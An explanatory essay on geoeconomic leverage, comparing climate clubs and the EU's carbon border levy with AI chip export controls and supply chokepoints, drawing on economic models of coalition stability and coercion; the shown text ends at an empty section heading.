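# Market access and supply chokepoints: how climate clubs and AI coalitions coerce outsiders

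## Denying a market and denying an input: the two kinds of leverage

Governments usually have no authority over a foreign state whose behaviour they want to change, so they often turn to trade. A coalition of states can refuse to buy what an outsider sells, or charge it for the right to sell. It can also refuse to sell something the outsider needs. The European Union uses a mild form of the first kind of leverage when it charges importers for the carbon emitted in making steel or cement, and some economists want to go further and put tariffs on countries that adopt no climate policy. The United States and several partners have used the second kind since 2022 by restricting China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them.

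*Market-access leverage* is pressure on outsiders through taxes or bans on what they sell into the coalition's market. A supermarket chain puts similar pressure on egg farmers when it stops stocking eggs from caged hens. The farmers can convert their barns or sell to another buyer at a lower price, and the worse that buyer's offer, the stronger the pressure.

Now suppose only one company makes the spare parts for a dairy's milking machine. If that company stops selling them, the dairy cannot solve its problem by accepting a worse price, and the machine stands idle until someone else learns to make the parts. *Chokepoint leverage* is pressure applied by withholding an input that few suppliers can make.

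A supermarket can pressure egg farms only if it is a large customer, however many farms produce eggs. A parts maker can be tiny and still pressure its buyers, as long as nobody can replace it. The costs to the side applying the pressure also differ. A tariff raises revenue for the state that imposes it, though its own consumers pay part of the tariff, while a supplier that refuses a sale loses the income from it.

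### Free riding and carbon leakage

Climate policy needs some kind of pressure because countries can free-ride on each other's emissions cuts. Suppose that cutting a tonne of carbon dioxide costs a country €50 and spares the whole world €100 of damage. The cut is worth making for the world as a whole, but if the country would suffer only 2% of that damage, it gains only €2 and does better by leaving the cutting to others. Every other country has the same incentive. States can't exclude a free rider from the benefits of a more stable climate, but they can exclude it from their markets. This is the basic idea of a *climate club*, a group of states that shares a climate policy and penalizes the trade of states that do not adopt it.

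A state that acts alone also faces *carbon leakage*, the shift of emitting production to places with weaker climate policy. In its proposal to widen the EU's carbon levy, the European Commission (2025) said this happens when companies move their plants abroad or when cheaper, dirtier imports displace domestic goods. Either way, the state loses industry with little benefit to the climate.

### How the EU charges an importer

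The EU responds to leakage with the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), a charge on the embedded emissions of certain imports, meaning the greenhouse gases released in making them. The European Commission's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* page lists six sectors: cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. Under the EU's Emissions Trading System, EU producers in carbon-intensive industries already need an allowance for each tonne they emit, and the CBAM puts a corresponding price on imports.

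The legal duty falls on the importer. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2083* (2025), a company that brings in more than 50 tonnes a year of steel, aluminium, fertiliser and cement combined must obtain the status of authorised declarant. Smaller importers are exempt, and the drafters chose the threshold so that at least 99% of embedded emissions would stay covered. (Electricity and hydrogen have no such exemption.)

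Each year the importer declares the emissions in its goods. It can use the foreign plant's own figures, which an accredited verifier has to check, or default values from the Commission. Where reliable data for an exporting country are missing, the default is the average of the ten exporting countries with the highest emission intensities, so a plant there that does not disclose its emissions is treated as a high emitter. The importer then buys one certificate per tonne of emissions and surrenders them to the authorities. If the producer has already paid a carbon price abroad, the importer subtracts it.

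Liability began on 1 January 2026, but member states will not start selling certificates for 2026 imports until February 2027. The first declarations are due on 30 September 2027.

Suppose an importer brought 1,000 tonnes of steel into the EU in the first quarter of 2026, and producing that steel had released 2,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The European Commission set the certificate price for that quarter at €75.36, so the full charge would be about €150,700. If the mill had paid its own government €20 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the importer would owe €40,000 less.

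The actual bill for 2026 is much smaller, because EU steelmakers still receive most of their allowances free and importers get a matching reduction. The EU is cutting those free allowances by 2.5% a year in 2026 and 2027, according to the International Carbon Action Partnership, a forum for governments with emissions trading systems. If the EU benchmark for this steel were 1.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel (a made-up figure), the importer would subtract 1,365 tonnes (97.5% of 1,400) and pay for the remaining 635, about €47,900 before any deduction for a foreign carbon price. An importer buying from a mill exactly at the benchmark would pay for only 2.5% of the emissions. Trade figures from the CBAM's first year are therefore weak evidence of how much pressure a full charge would exert.

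This affects foreign producers indirectly, through their EU customers. Akin's *USTR Seeks Business Input On The EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2026), a law firm's note for American companies, describes these customers asking suppliers for emissions data and third-party verification, and trying to pass the cost back to them. More producers will soon get such requests, because EU legislators have provisionally agreed to extend the levy to 417 more products, made largely of steel or aluminium, from 2028 (Shah and Meijer, *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy*, 2026).

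### Why a border levy is not a club penalty

The CBAM taxes the carbon in goods, while a club penalty would tax non-membership, so the two can fall on different countries. If a country has no climate policy but its mills melt scrap in electric furnaces, its steel carries few direct emissions and its exporters owe little under the CBAM. A second country may use regulation and subsidies to lower emissions, without a carbon price, while its mills still burn coal. Its exporters get no deduction from the CBAM charge, because only a carbon price counts. A club that accepted regulation as a climate policy would admit the second country and penalize the first.

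The penalty could also be far broader. In the version that the economist William Nordhaus proposed in 2015, members put a uniform tariff on everything that non-members sell them. Nobody has built such a club, so economists have to use models to study whether it would hold together. *Climate club politics* (Unger, 2026) reviews 136 publications on climate clubs and compares them with existing clubs, none of which uses tariffs or a CBAM. Many are closer to technical forums, whose members share knowledge and help each other write policy. The G7 and Germany initiated the body called the Climate Club in 2022, and it has grown from the G7 countries to 46 members.

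Unger also holds that the EU is not a climate club and that the CBAM is a domestic policy instrument. That seems right as a matter of law, though it understates the CBAM's influence on outsiders. One stated purpose of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/956* (2023), in Article 1, is to give foreign producers a reason to cut emissions. The deduction also gives foreign governments a reason to price carbon, because they can then collect money that would otherwise go to Europe. The CBAM is best read as a mild, partial test of market-access leverage, so a finding that it did not change anyone's behavior would not show that a Nordhaus tariff would fail.

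### Who holds the AI chip supply chain

Training and running AI systems takes *compute*, processing power that comes mostly from specialized chips. The *AI coalition* is the set of states that coordinate, formally or not, to control access to those chips, chipmaking equipment and compute. Its leverage comes from how few companies can do each step of chip production. In *Digital Disintegration* (2025), Georgetown University political economist Stephen Weymouth puts Nvidia's share of data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work) at 92% and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share of the world's foundry output (chips made to other companies' designs) at 65%.

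| Step | What it supplies | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | The layout of the processor, and the software that programmers use to run it | Nvidia (United States), 92% of data-centre GPUs |
| Fabrication | The finished silicon | TSMC (Taiwan), 65% of foundry output in late 2024 |
| Memory | High-bandwidth memory, stacked beside the processor to feed it data | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) |
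| Lithography | Machines that print circuit patterns on silicon with light | ASML (Netherlands), the only commercial seller of the most advanced type |

The 92% figure excludes AI chips that are not GPUs, such as those Google designs for itself, so Nvidia's share of all AI compute is lower. The 65% figure understates TSMC's share of the most advanced chips because it comes from a ranking of foundries across all types of chips, including simpler ones for cars. Both figures are a year or two old.

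The AI supply chain is unusually concentrated, even among dangerous technologies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports that each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps of the AI chain have one to three.

Governments enforce tariffs through their own customs services, but supply chokepoints belong to companies such as Nvidia and ASML, which answer to their shareholders and lose customers when they deny access. Weymouth argues that such firms hold "infrastructural power", a private authority over who gets access, and that states form blocs largely to gain that power. Other political scientists put more weight on the states, which exploit their central place in trade networks, a practice known as weaponized interdependence.

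### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its chips in California and TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. Shipping the chips from Taiwan to China can require an American licence even if they never enter the United States. An *export control* is a legal requirement to hold a licence before selling a listed item to certain buyers or places. The main American controls on commercial technology, the Export Administration Regulations, apply to US-made products anywhere in the world. They also cover a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, 25% for most destinations.

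The foreign direct product rule goes further and can cover an item with no American parts. The item falls under US jurisdiction if its maker used specified American technology or software, or a plant whose essential equipment is itself a product of American technology. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department wrote a version of this rule for advanced AI chips. Practically every advanced chip factory runs on American design software and American tools, so the rule covers nearly every advanced chip. The rule's reach therefore depends on a chokepoint in the supply of software and tools, which also gives TSMC a strong reason to obey, since Washington could otherwise cut it off from the tools.

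Dutch and Japanese export controls are separate national laws. Japan added 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment to its control list in July 2023, and the Netherlands introduced a licence requirement for advanced equipment that September. Neither measure names China. The Dutch government decides on Dutch licences and can grant one that Washington would prefer it to refuse. But Washington has some leverage over both countries. It exempted their exporters when it extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment in December 2024, and it could withdraw that exemption. Weymouth calls the American measures "formally unilateral" but coordinated with the Dutch and the Japanese. No public treaty binds the three countries, so each can loosen its rules without breaching one.

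### Wanting outsiders in, or wanting them behind

A climate club uses its tariff to get outsiders to join, so the tariff works best when every outsider has joined and nobody pays it. A coalition that denies an input may instead want to keep outsiders out. In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in advanced logic and memory chips. If the aim is to keep that lead, the target can do nothing to earn access to the chips, and its only sensible response is to build its own.

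This difference in aim has to be tested against evidence, and some facts already count against a simple version of it. Belfield proposes a scheme in which states could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their AI regulation. This would use a chokepoint but leave supply open to states that complied. Weymouth recounts that the United Arab Emirates agreed to adopt American technology security standards in return for Nvidia chips. Washington also tried *tiered access*, in which the supplier assigns countries to classes with different rights to buy, in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, but dropped the plan that May. Market access can also be leverage over AI as well as climate, since the EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers AI systems to EU users.

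The aim of coercion probably depends more on the target than on the kind of leverage. This claim looks strongest for China. It would be wrong if China could reopen sales by meeting a stated condition, and it would need to be narrowed if climate coalitions kept their charges on countries that had met the terms.

### Four questions

The comparison turns on enforcement, defection, legitimacy and durability.

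Enforcing either kind of leverage requires catching evasion. Exporters can avoid a carbon levy through *resource shuffling*, which means sending the cleanest part of their existing output to the taxed market and the rest elsewhere, so that total emissions don't change. Chip buyers can turn to *diversion*, in which a permitted buyer passes controlled goods to a barred one, or to *remote access*, which means renting chips in another country's data centre. Prosecutions and customs records document only the cases that were detected.

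*Defection* is a member's failure to apply the coalition's penalty or denial, either openly or through lax enforcement. In the related practice of *backfilling*, one supplier sells the target what another has stopped selling. Economic models can isolate the incentive to do either, given assumptions about what governments want. Company accounts and trade data can be used to estimate the lost sales, but not to separate the effect of a control from other changes in the market that year.

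Legitimacy concerns the *excluded states*, the countries outside the coalition that its penalties or denials affect. Trade rulings settle whether a measure is lawful, but not whether India or Brazil accepts it. Votes and diplomatic statements are better evidence of acceptance, although governments also use them to bargain.

How long the leverage lasts depends on how the target responds. The target may comply, or it may pursue *indigenization*, replacing the denied import with its own production. It may also hold a *counter-chokepoint*, an input it controls and can withhold in return. China's controls on strategic raw materials are the obvious example. Relevant evidence includes production statistics, the record of retaliation, and older cases such as the Cold War technology embargo, whose outcome is known, although technology changed more slowly then.

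## Economic models of a club that taxes outsiders' exports

In economic models of a climate club, each government joins if its national income would be higher inside the club than outside. The models leave out lobbies, elections, resentment and goodwill, so a real coalition might be more or less stable than they predict.

### Why voluntary coalitions stay small

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, starts with countries that act alone. Each country sets its carbon price equal to the damage it suffers from a tonne of emissions. A country with 10% of world output and 10% of the damage therefore sets its price at 10% of the *social cost of carbon*, which is the damage a tonne does to the whole world. Given the actual sizes of countries, Nordhaus estimates that the average carbon price would be about 12% of the efficient level.

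Countries could do better by agreeing to count each other's damages, but the agreement breaks down as more countries join. To see why, suppose all countries are identical, a tonne emitted anywhere costs each of them *g* dollars, and each cuts *k* tonnes for every dollar on its carbon price. A coalition of *m* countries sets its price at *mg*. Together the members cut *m*²*gk* tonnes, which spares each of them damage worth *m*²*g*²*k*. Each member's own cuts cost it half that amount, so its net gain is *m*²*g*²*k*/2.

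If one member leaves, the others stop counting its damages, so they lower their carbon price and together cut (*m*−1)²*gk* tonnes. The leaver benefits from those cuts without bearing any of their cost. It also makes the small cut that its own damages justify, so its net gain is (*m*−1)² + 1/2.

| Members | Gain from staying | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 9.5 |
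| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

A fourth member always does better by leaving. Since *g* and *k* cancel out, this is true however bad climate change is and however cheap it is to cut emissions. Nordhaus also finds that stable coalitions have two or three members. If ten identical countries paired off, the average carbon price would double, but only to a fifth of the efficient price.

Nordhaus tested whether the differences between real countries could allow a larger coalition. He put the countries that accepted binding targets under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol into a fuller model with no penalty for leaving. In every run, the coalition collapsed until each country was acting alone.

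### How Nordhaus's club works

The fuller model divides the world into 15 regions: the EU, eight single countries (the United States, China, India, Russia, Japan, Canada, South Africa and Brazil) and six groups such as Latin America and tropical Africa. It covers a single period, centred on 2011. For each region, it specifies output, emissions, the cost of cutting emissions and trade with the other regions.

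Members must keep their domestic carbon price at or above a common target, using a tax, tradable permits or both. They trade with each other without penalty and charge non-members a uniform tariff. The tariff does not depend on the carbon content of the goods, because all of a non-member's emissions do harm and most of them do not come from making exports. The United States, for instance, exports less than 1% of the electricity it generates, so a duty on the carbon in its exports would barely affect its coal plants.

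A coalition is stable if no group of regions could all gain by joining or leaving it. This is stricter than the usual test, which checks only whether a single country would gain by leaving. With 15 regions there are 32,768 possible coalitions. Nordhaus's program starts from one of them, picks a random group of regions, switches their membership if all of them would gain, and repeats until it finds no group that would all gain by switching.

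The model rules out side payments because they can make any deal unstable. Suppose three regions split a gain of 300 equally. Two of them can propose taking 110 each and leaving 80 for the third. The third can then make one of them a better offer, and the bargaining never settles. Ruling out side payments is convenient for the theory but awkward in practice, since poorer countries would probably ask for money. Nordhaus would instead exempt countries below some income threshold.

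His example of the American decision shows how the tariff works. It assumes a target price of $25 a tonne, a 4% tariff, and a club that includes every high-income country except the United States. Figures are in billions of 2011 dollars a year.

| | United States joins | United States stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Climate damage avoided | 10.7 | 7.3 |
| Total with no tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 |
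| Trade effect of the 4% tariff | 36.7 | −15.6 |
| Total with the tariff | 35.5 | −8.6 |

The United States is $8.2 billion better off outside the club if there is no tariff, but $44.1 billion better off inside if there is one. About 70% of that swing comes from what the United States gains by charging tariffs on the remaining non-members, and 30% from the tariffs it avoids. The gain from charging non-members disappears once everyone has joined, but the benefit of avoiding tariffs remains. Nordhaus estimates that leaving a club of all the other regions would cost the United States $10 billion a year even with a tariff of only 2%.

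### Who joins at which tariff

Nordhaus ran the model for 44 combinations of a target carbon price ($12.50, $25, $50 or $100 a tonne) and a tariff (0% to 10%). In each run he set the social cost of carbon equal to the target price, so the target was always the efficient price. With no tariff, no region joined at any target price. The table gives some of the other results.

| Target price per tonne | Tariff | Result |
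|---|---|---|
| $25 | 1% | 9 of 15 regions join |
| $25 | 3% | The club achieves all the possible gains from cooperation |
| $50 | 2% | No stable coalition; about 3 regions belong at any time |
| $50 | 5% | The club achieves over 90% of the possible gains |
| $50 | 6% | 13 of 15 regions join |
| $100 | 9% | No stable coalition; about 4 regions belong at any time |
| $100 | 10% | Some regions still stay out |

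At medium tariffs, a $100 target led to a lower average carbon price than a $50 target, because most regions preferred to pay the tariff. Regions with carbon-heavy economies stayed out most often. Across all runs with a tariff, Canada joined in 88% and South Africa in 45%.

The regions would also disagree about the target. Nordhaus calculates that, when the social cost of carbon is $25, South Africa would do best with a target of $9 a tonne, China with $14, the United States with $28 and the EU with $38. His model takes the target as given and omits the bargaining over it.

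### Why a small tariff cannot support a high carbon price

A hypothetical country deciding whether to join the club sells it $100 billion of goods a year and faces a 5% tariff. If its exporters absorb half of the tariff by lowering their prices, staying out costs the country about $2.5 billion a year.

Joining the club at a carbon price of $50 a tonne means making all the emissions cuts that cost less than that, which for this country is 50 million tonnes. The cost rises from almost nothing for the first tonne to $50 for the last, averaging $25, and the country joins at a total cost of $1.25 billion.

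Now the club raises its price to $100. If the cost of cutting each additional tonne keeps rising in a straight line, joining would require the country to cut 100 million tonnes at an average of $50 each, for a total of $5 billion. Paying the tariff costs less, so the country stays out. It would join only if the price were below about $71, where the two costs are equal.

Doubling the carbon price doubles both the tonnes a country cuts and the average cost per tonne, so the total cost of the cuts quadruples. The cost of facing the tariff does not depend on the carbon price. The tariff the club needs to bring this country in therefore also quadruples, from 2.5% at $50 a tonne to 10% at $100.

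A country joins if its extra emissions cuts cost less than the sum of the climate damage those cuts spare it, the tariffs it avoids, and what it gains from tariffs on the remaining outsiders. The example leaves out the climate benefit, which is small for most countries, and the gain from tariffs on outsiders, which can be large while the club is small.

High targets also shrink the club's market because fewer regions join, so the tariff costs outsiders less and even fewer join. These estimates depend heavily on the assumed cost of cutting emissions. When Nordhaus varied that cost by a factor of three, the results at $50 and $100 changed considerably, whereas a sixfold change in the importer's optimal tariff hardly mattered.

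Efficient climate policy usually calls for a carbon price that rises over time, so a club that works at $50 would need steeper tariffs later unless cutting emissions became cheaper. Nordhaus noted that a one-period model cannot show whether a club would survive the rising carbon price.

### Why a large importer can gain from its own tariff

Most sanctions hurt the side that imposes them. If Europe restricts imports of Russian energy, Europeans pay more for energy. A tariff may not hurt a large importer, because foreign sellers would rather cut their prices than lose the market.

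In the invented example, exporters cut their prices by 2.5%. Buyers in the club then pay about 2.5% more, or $2.5 billion on $100 billion of imports, while their governments collect about $5 billion in tariffs. The club therefore gains about $2.5 billion, which the outsider loses. Economists call this a terms-of-trade gain because the club pays foreign sellers less for its imports. A small importer gets no such gain, because foreign sellers have no need to cut their prices for it, and its own consumers then pay the whole tariff.

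The importer's gain from a tariff has a limit, because a higher tariff also stops some trade that would have benefited both sides, and this loss grows faster than the gain. In the January 2025 draft of *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, the economists Farrokhi and Lashkaripour estimate that the importer's best tariff has a median of about 17% across products. All of Nordhaus's tariffs are below that. On these estimates, a club member gains by carrying out the threat, so outsiders have reason to believe it.

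### What happens if outsiders retaliate

Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate. He proposes changing trade law to permit the penalty and prohibit retaliation, but this leaves much of the problem unsolved because the outsiders would have to agree to the change.

Suppose the country in the example also buys $100 billion of goods from the club and puts its own 5% tariff on them. If the club's exporters absorb half of that tariff, the country recovers about $2.5 billion. Its net loss from staying out is then only the value of the trade that the two tariffs prevent, so it has little reason to join even at $50 a tonne. The club's gain also disappears. Retaliation is effective for an economy the size of China or the United States, but much less so for a small country, because the club's exporters have no need to lower their prices to sell there.

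In *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025) drop the assumption that outsiders stay passive. In the draft's model of many countries and industries, non-members respond to the club with the tariffs that serve them best, and the club can still attract every country if its initial members are large enough and its carbon price is moderate.

The draft also models a general tariff war, in which every government sets the carbon and border taxes that are best for itself. World consumption falls by 0.5%, and the EU and the United States each lose 0.3%. South Korea is the only country or region in the model whose consumption rises. Punishment therefore costs little only if the other side does not retaliate, or if the threat works so well that nobody has to carry it out.

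### Border taxes compared with membership penalties

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour compare a club with border taxes on carbon, a policy closer to the EU's levy. Even optimally set border taxes deliver only 3.4% of the emissions cut that globally optimal carbon pricing could achieve. In the draft, governments acting in their own interest cut global emissions by 5.4% without border taxes. Border taxes cut the remaining emissions by 1.3%, while optimal carbon prices everywhere would cut them by 37.6%.

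They give three reasons for the weak effect. First, over 80% of the emissions from production come from industries that trade little, with trade worth less than 15% of their output. Second, border taxes reduce the demand for fossil fuels, which makes them cheaper, so countries without a carbon price burn more. Third, the modelled taxes charge each foreign firm for its industry's national average emissions, so no firm can lower its bill by cutting its own emissions. The third reason applies less to the CBAM, since an importer can declare a plant's own verified emissions. The 3.4% figure may therefore understate what the CBAM could do, though the CBAM covers far fewer goods than the modelled taxes and shares the other two weaknesses.

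A club that penalizes outsiders with tariffs achieves 33% to 68% of the optimal cut in emissions, depending on its core, meaning the countries that form the club before anyone else decides. The low end of the published range is for a core of the EU alone, and the high end is for a core of the EU, the United States and China. The draft has the same headline results and also gives the highest carbon price at which every country would still join.

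| Core members | Highest carbon price per tonne | Fall in global emissions | Share of the optimal cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | $36 | 13.4% | 33% |
| EU and United States | $53 | 18.6% | 45% |
| EU, United States and China | $89 | 28.0% | 68% |

The optimal price in this model is $156 a tonne, and emissions fall by 41%. Countries join in waves because each new member enlarges the market that outsiders would lose. If the EU and the United States form the core, Canada, Brazil, South Korea and Turkey are among the first to join, and India and Australia are the last.

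The $53 price is close to the $50 at which Nordhaus's club starts to struggle, even though the two models treat trade and retaliation differently, which is some reason to trust the rough size of the limit. The finding that every country joins deserves less weight, because Farrokhi and Lashkaripour searched for the highest price at which every country would join.

A bigger problem is that the core members have no choice. The rules bind them to the carbon price and the penalties, and Farrokhi and Lashkaripour check only that each member ends up better off than it is today, not whether it would do better still by leaving while the others carry on. Free riding of this kind broke up the voluntary coalitions at the start of this section. It could also break up a core of three, although a leaver would now face tariffs.

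Farrokhi and Lashkaripour tested their model against data by using it to predict how emissions would respond to the changes in carbon taxes between 2014 and 2022. They found no significant correlation between the model's errors and the tax changes, which supports the part of the model that links carbon prices to emissions. There is no comparable test of the part that predicts which countries would join the club.

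### A club with two tiers

A club that begins with a few members has to make expensive emissions cuts at home while cheap ones go unused elsewhere. In *Tiered Climate Clubs*, Iverson (2024) proposes asking less of outsiders. A small first tier sets its own carbon price. Every other country must price carbon at a fixed fraction, called the match rate, of the first tier's average price or face tariffs.

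Matching makes the first tier more ambitious, much as a donor gives more when someone else has promised to match the gift. Suppose countries differ only in size, and the first tier has 22% of the world's output, emissions and climate damage. Alone, it would price carbon at 22% of the social cost of carbon, since it suffers 22% of the damage. If the other 78% of the world matches at a rate of 42%, the first tier's best price rises to 22% + 0.42 × 78%, or about 55% of the social cost.

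Matching also makes a given cut in emissions cheaper. Iverson calculates that if countries with 22% of emissions do all the cutting, the cut costs 11.3 times as much as it would if every country shared the work efficiently. A match rate of only 10% lowers that to 2.5 times.

The full model replaces most of Nordhaus's regional groups with individual countries, and its most plausible first tier is the EU and the United States. They price carbon at 60% of its social cost, and global emissions cuts reach about a third of the efficient level, compared with 7% when countries act alone and 9% when the EU and the United States form an ordinary club that nobody else joins. With Iverson's social cost of $120 a tonne, the carbon price is about $72 for the first tier and about $30 for the rest.

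Earlier versions of the paper reported more optimistic numbers because they measured economies at market exchange rates, while the method Iverson took from Nordhaus adjusts for differences in local prices. The error made the EU and the United States look much less carbon-intensive than everyone else, which understated what a high carbon price would cost them. Correcting it significantly lowered the first tier's best carbon price.

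The match rate is also questionable, because Iverson does not model retaliation. Iverson assumes that a first tier can impose a match rate equal to its share of world GDP, which is 42% for the EU and the United States, without starting a trade war. As a check, Iverson calculates the tariffs this would require, which are under 1% for Britain and Canada and closer to 5% for Australia and Brazil. Even these modest tariffs can provoke retaliation.

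The United States is the hardest country to hold to a carbon price. To keep it at the price that is best for the two partners together, the EU would have to threaten a tariff of more than 7%. If Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia joined the threat, a tariff of less than 4% would be enough. Iverson cites an earlier trade model by Christoph Böhringer and Thomas Rutherford, who concluded that the United States may be "too big to punish". If the partners make no threats against each other, global emissions cuts fall to 16% of the efficient level.

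The United States would also gain slightly more, about $3.6 billion a year, if Britain took its place in the first tier. China gains almost $70 billion a year in the second tier and would lose $10 billion by moving up, mainly because its economy is so carbon-intensive. Iverson's club differs from the one Farrokhi and Lashkaripour modelled, so these figures do not carry over directly, but they make it doubtful that China or the United States would volunteer for the core on which the 68% depends.

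## Economic models of a coalition that withholds an input

Models of denial start from how well a buyer that loses access to an input could manage with whatever other suppliers can offer.

### How networks create chokepoints

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Farrell and Newman explain that chokepoints usually form without anyone planning them. Banks want to join the payment network that other banks already use, so the largest network attracts most of the new members. Companies also centralize their dealings to keep complicated business manageable. Networks that carry money, information and goods therefore develop hubs, which have far more connections than other points. A state with legal authority over a hub can use other countries' dependence on it to put pressure on them, which Farrell and Newman call "weaponized interdependence".

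The state can watch what passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut a rival off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. Watching requires only the power to make the hub hand over data, while cutting a rival off requires the power to make the hub refuse customers. The United States can do both with SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, as long as its allies agree. It can obtain data from internet companies without its allies' consent, but it has no domestic institutions that could order those companies to cut other countries out of the network.

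The AI chip trade resembles the SWIFT case, since a complete denial also needs Dutch and Japanese cooperation.

Farrell and Newman argued against the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who expected dependence to be mutual and lopsided networks to even out over time. Two case histories, of finance and the internet, are not enough to establish how quickly a lopsided network evens out, which depends partly on how dependent countries respond once they expect pressure.

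### What a threat can extract

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a dominant country, or hegemon, that controls an input other countries want. Its main example is financial services, but the reasoning applies to any input that works better or costs less when more people use it.

The model has three stages. Governments first set taxes and subsidies for their own companies. The hegemon then makes each foreign company a take-it-or-leave-it offer, demanding money or a change in behaviour in return for continued access. Finally, the companies accept or refuse, and production takes place.

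Suppose a bank earns $100 million a year with access to the American payment system and would earn $70 million with only its home country's system. The $70 million is its *outside option*, what it gets if it refuses the demands of the hegemon, here the United States. The bank will accept any demand that costs it no more than $30 million a year. Economists call this limit the participation constraint. Clayton and colleagues write it as *V* − *T* ≥ *V*°, where *V* is what the bank earns with access, *T* is what it pays the hegemon and *V*° is its outside option. The hegemon's power over the bank is the gap between *V* and *V*°.

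The hegemon can widen that gap by making its own system better or the alternative worse. Suppose it also requires foreign banks to route fewer payments through their home systems. A home system with fewer users is less useful, so the outside option might fall to $60 million, and the hegemon can demand $40 million. Each bank accepts because its own choice barely affects the home system, even though together the banks weaken their only alternative.

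### Why targets protect themselves too much

A government that expects this will try to prevent it. The hegemon takes everything above the bank's outside option, so the bank ends up with $60 million however good the American system is. Its government can help only by raising that outside option. In the basic model, the best way to do so is to ban the hegemon's service outright and subsidize the home alternative. If that raised the bank's earnings at home to $80 million, the country would be $20 million better off.

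The bank could have earned $100 million with both systems, so $20 million is lost and the hegemon collects nothing. Each country that leaves the shared system also makes it less useful to those that remain, which gives them more reason to leave. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop". In the basic model, every country would be better off with neither coercion nor protection against it.

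Clayton and colleagues describe complete fragmentation as an extreme outcome that depends on economies of scale, or on prices that shift when a country changes its purchases. Without either, a government's best response is to do nothing, because no policy could improve its companies' outside option. The case for protection is strong in chipmaking, which has large economies of scale.

Companies seem to respond roughly as the model predicts. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) describes using AI language models to read company earnings calls and analysts' reports. Chinese companies responded to the chip controls by increasing research and development at home, while Western companies mostly reported complying with American demands to sell less to China. Such sources can show plans that trade statistics miss, but executives have reasons to impress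 investors and regulators, and more research spending does not necessarily produce a competitive chip.

The hegemon can earn more by limiting its demands. If it could credibly promise to take only $10 million from the bank, the bank would keep $90 million, its government would have no reason to impose the ban, and the hegemon would earn $10 million instead of nothing. Clayton and colleagues interpret the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization partly as promises of this kind. Countries that buy American chips have had less assurance, because the United States dropped its tiered-access rule within months of announcing it.

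### Why the last few percent of supply matter most

How much a denial hurts depends on the share of supply the coalition controls and on how easily buyers can switch suppliers. The *elasticity of substitution*, *e*, measures how easily they can switch. If one supplier's price rises by 1% relative to the others, buyers reduce their orders from it by about *e*% relative to their orders from the others. A high *e* means the suppliers' products are close substitutes.

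In the standard model of such buyers, the cost *P* of a unit of the input follows from a sum with one term for each supplier. The sum equals *P*^(1−*e*), and each supplier's term is proportional to its share of the buyer's spending. If suppliers with a combined share *s* withdraw, only 1 − *s* of the sum remains. The cost of the input is therefore multiplied by

(1 − *s*)^(−1/(*e* − 1)).

The table gives this multiple for several shares and elasticities. The figures are illustrations, not estimates for AI chips.

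| Share of supply withheld | *e* = 2 | *e* = 3 | *e* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 85% | 6.7 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 95% | 20 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 100 | 10 | 2.5 |

At an elasticity of 3, a coalition with 99% of supply can make the input ten times as expensive. If a rival's share then grows from 1% to 10%, the multiple falls to 3.2, which removes about three-quarters of the extra cost. Growth from 10% to 50% removes only about another fifth of the original extra cost. A higher elasticity weakens the threat at every share. At 6, a coalition with 99% of supply can make the input only 2.5 times as expensive.

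The rival's growth reduces the coalition's leverage less when leverage is measured by harm to the whole economy. Suppose the input makes up 1% of a country's spending and its companies keep spending the same share on it as the price rises. A tenfold price increase then raises the economy's overall costs by about 2.3%, and a 3.2-fold increase raises them by about 1.2%, so the rival's growth halves the leverage.

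Clayton and colleagues write in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* that a target must accept almost any terms from a hegemon that controls 95% of an input, but that at 85% the hegemon's leverage "dissipates rapidly". The table supports a milder version of this claim, since at an elasticity of 3 a coalition with 85% can still make the input 2.6 times as expensive.

Buying from the rival does not make the target equally dependent on it. At the same elasticity, losing a supplier with 10% of the market raises the input's cost by only about 5%. A country can therefore become much safer by moving a small part of its purchases, provided it does so for inputs that one supplier almost totally controls.

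Clayton and colleagues applied a fuller version of the formula, which allows for domestic suppliers, to trade data for 2019. They set the elasticity at 6 for goods and 1.78 for financial services. At 1.78, losing 90% of supply would multiply the cost by about 19. The United States and its allies often provide more than 80% or 90% of a country's foreign financial services. They found that finance is an important source of American power, while almost all of China's power comes from manufactured goods.

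Russia's experience gives the argument some support. After annexing Crimea in 2014, Russia developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger think this helps explain why the financial sanctions of 2022 did less damage than many expected. But Russia also kept selling oil and gas to China and India, so it is hard to tell how much of its resilience came from the payment systems.

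### Refusing to buy in the same model

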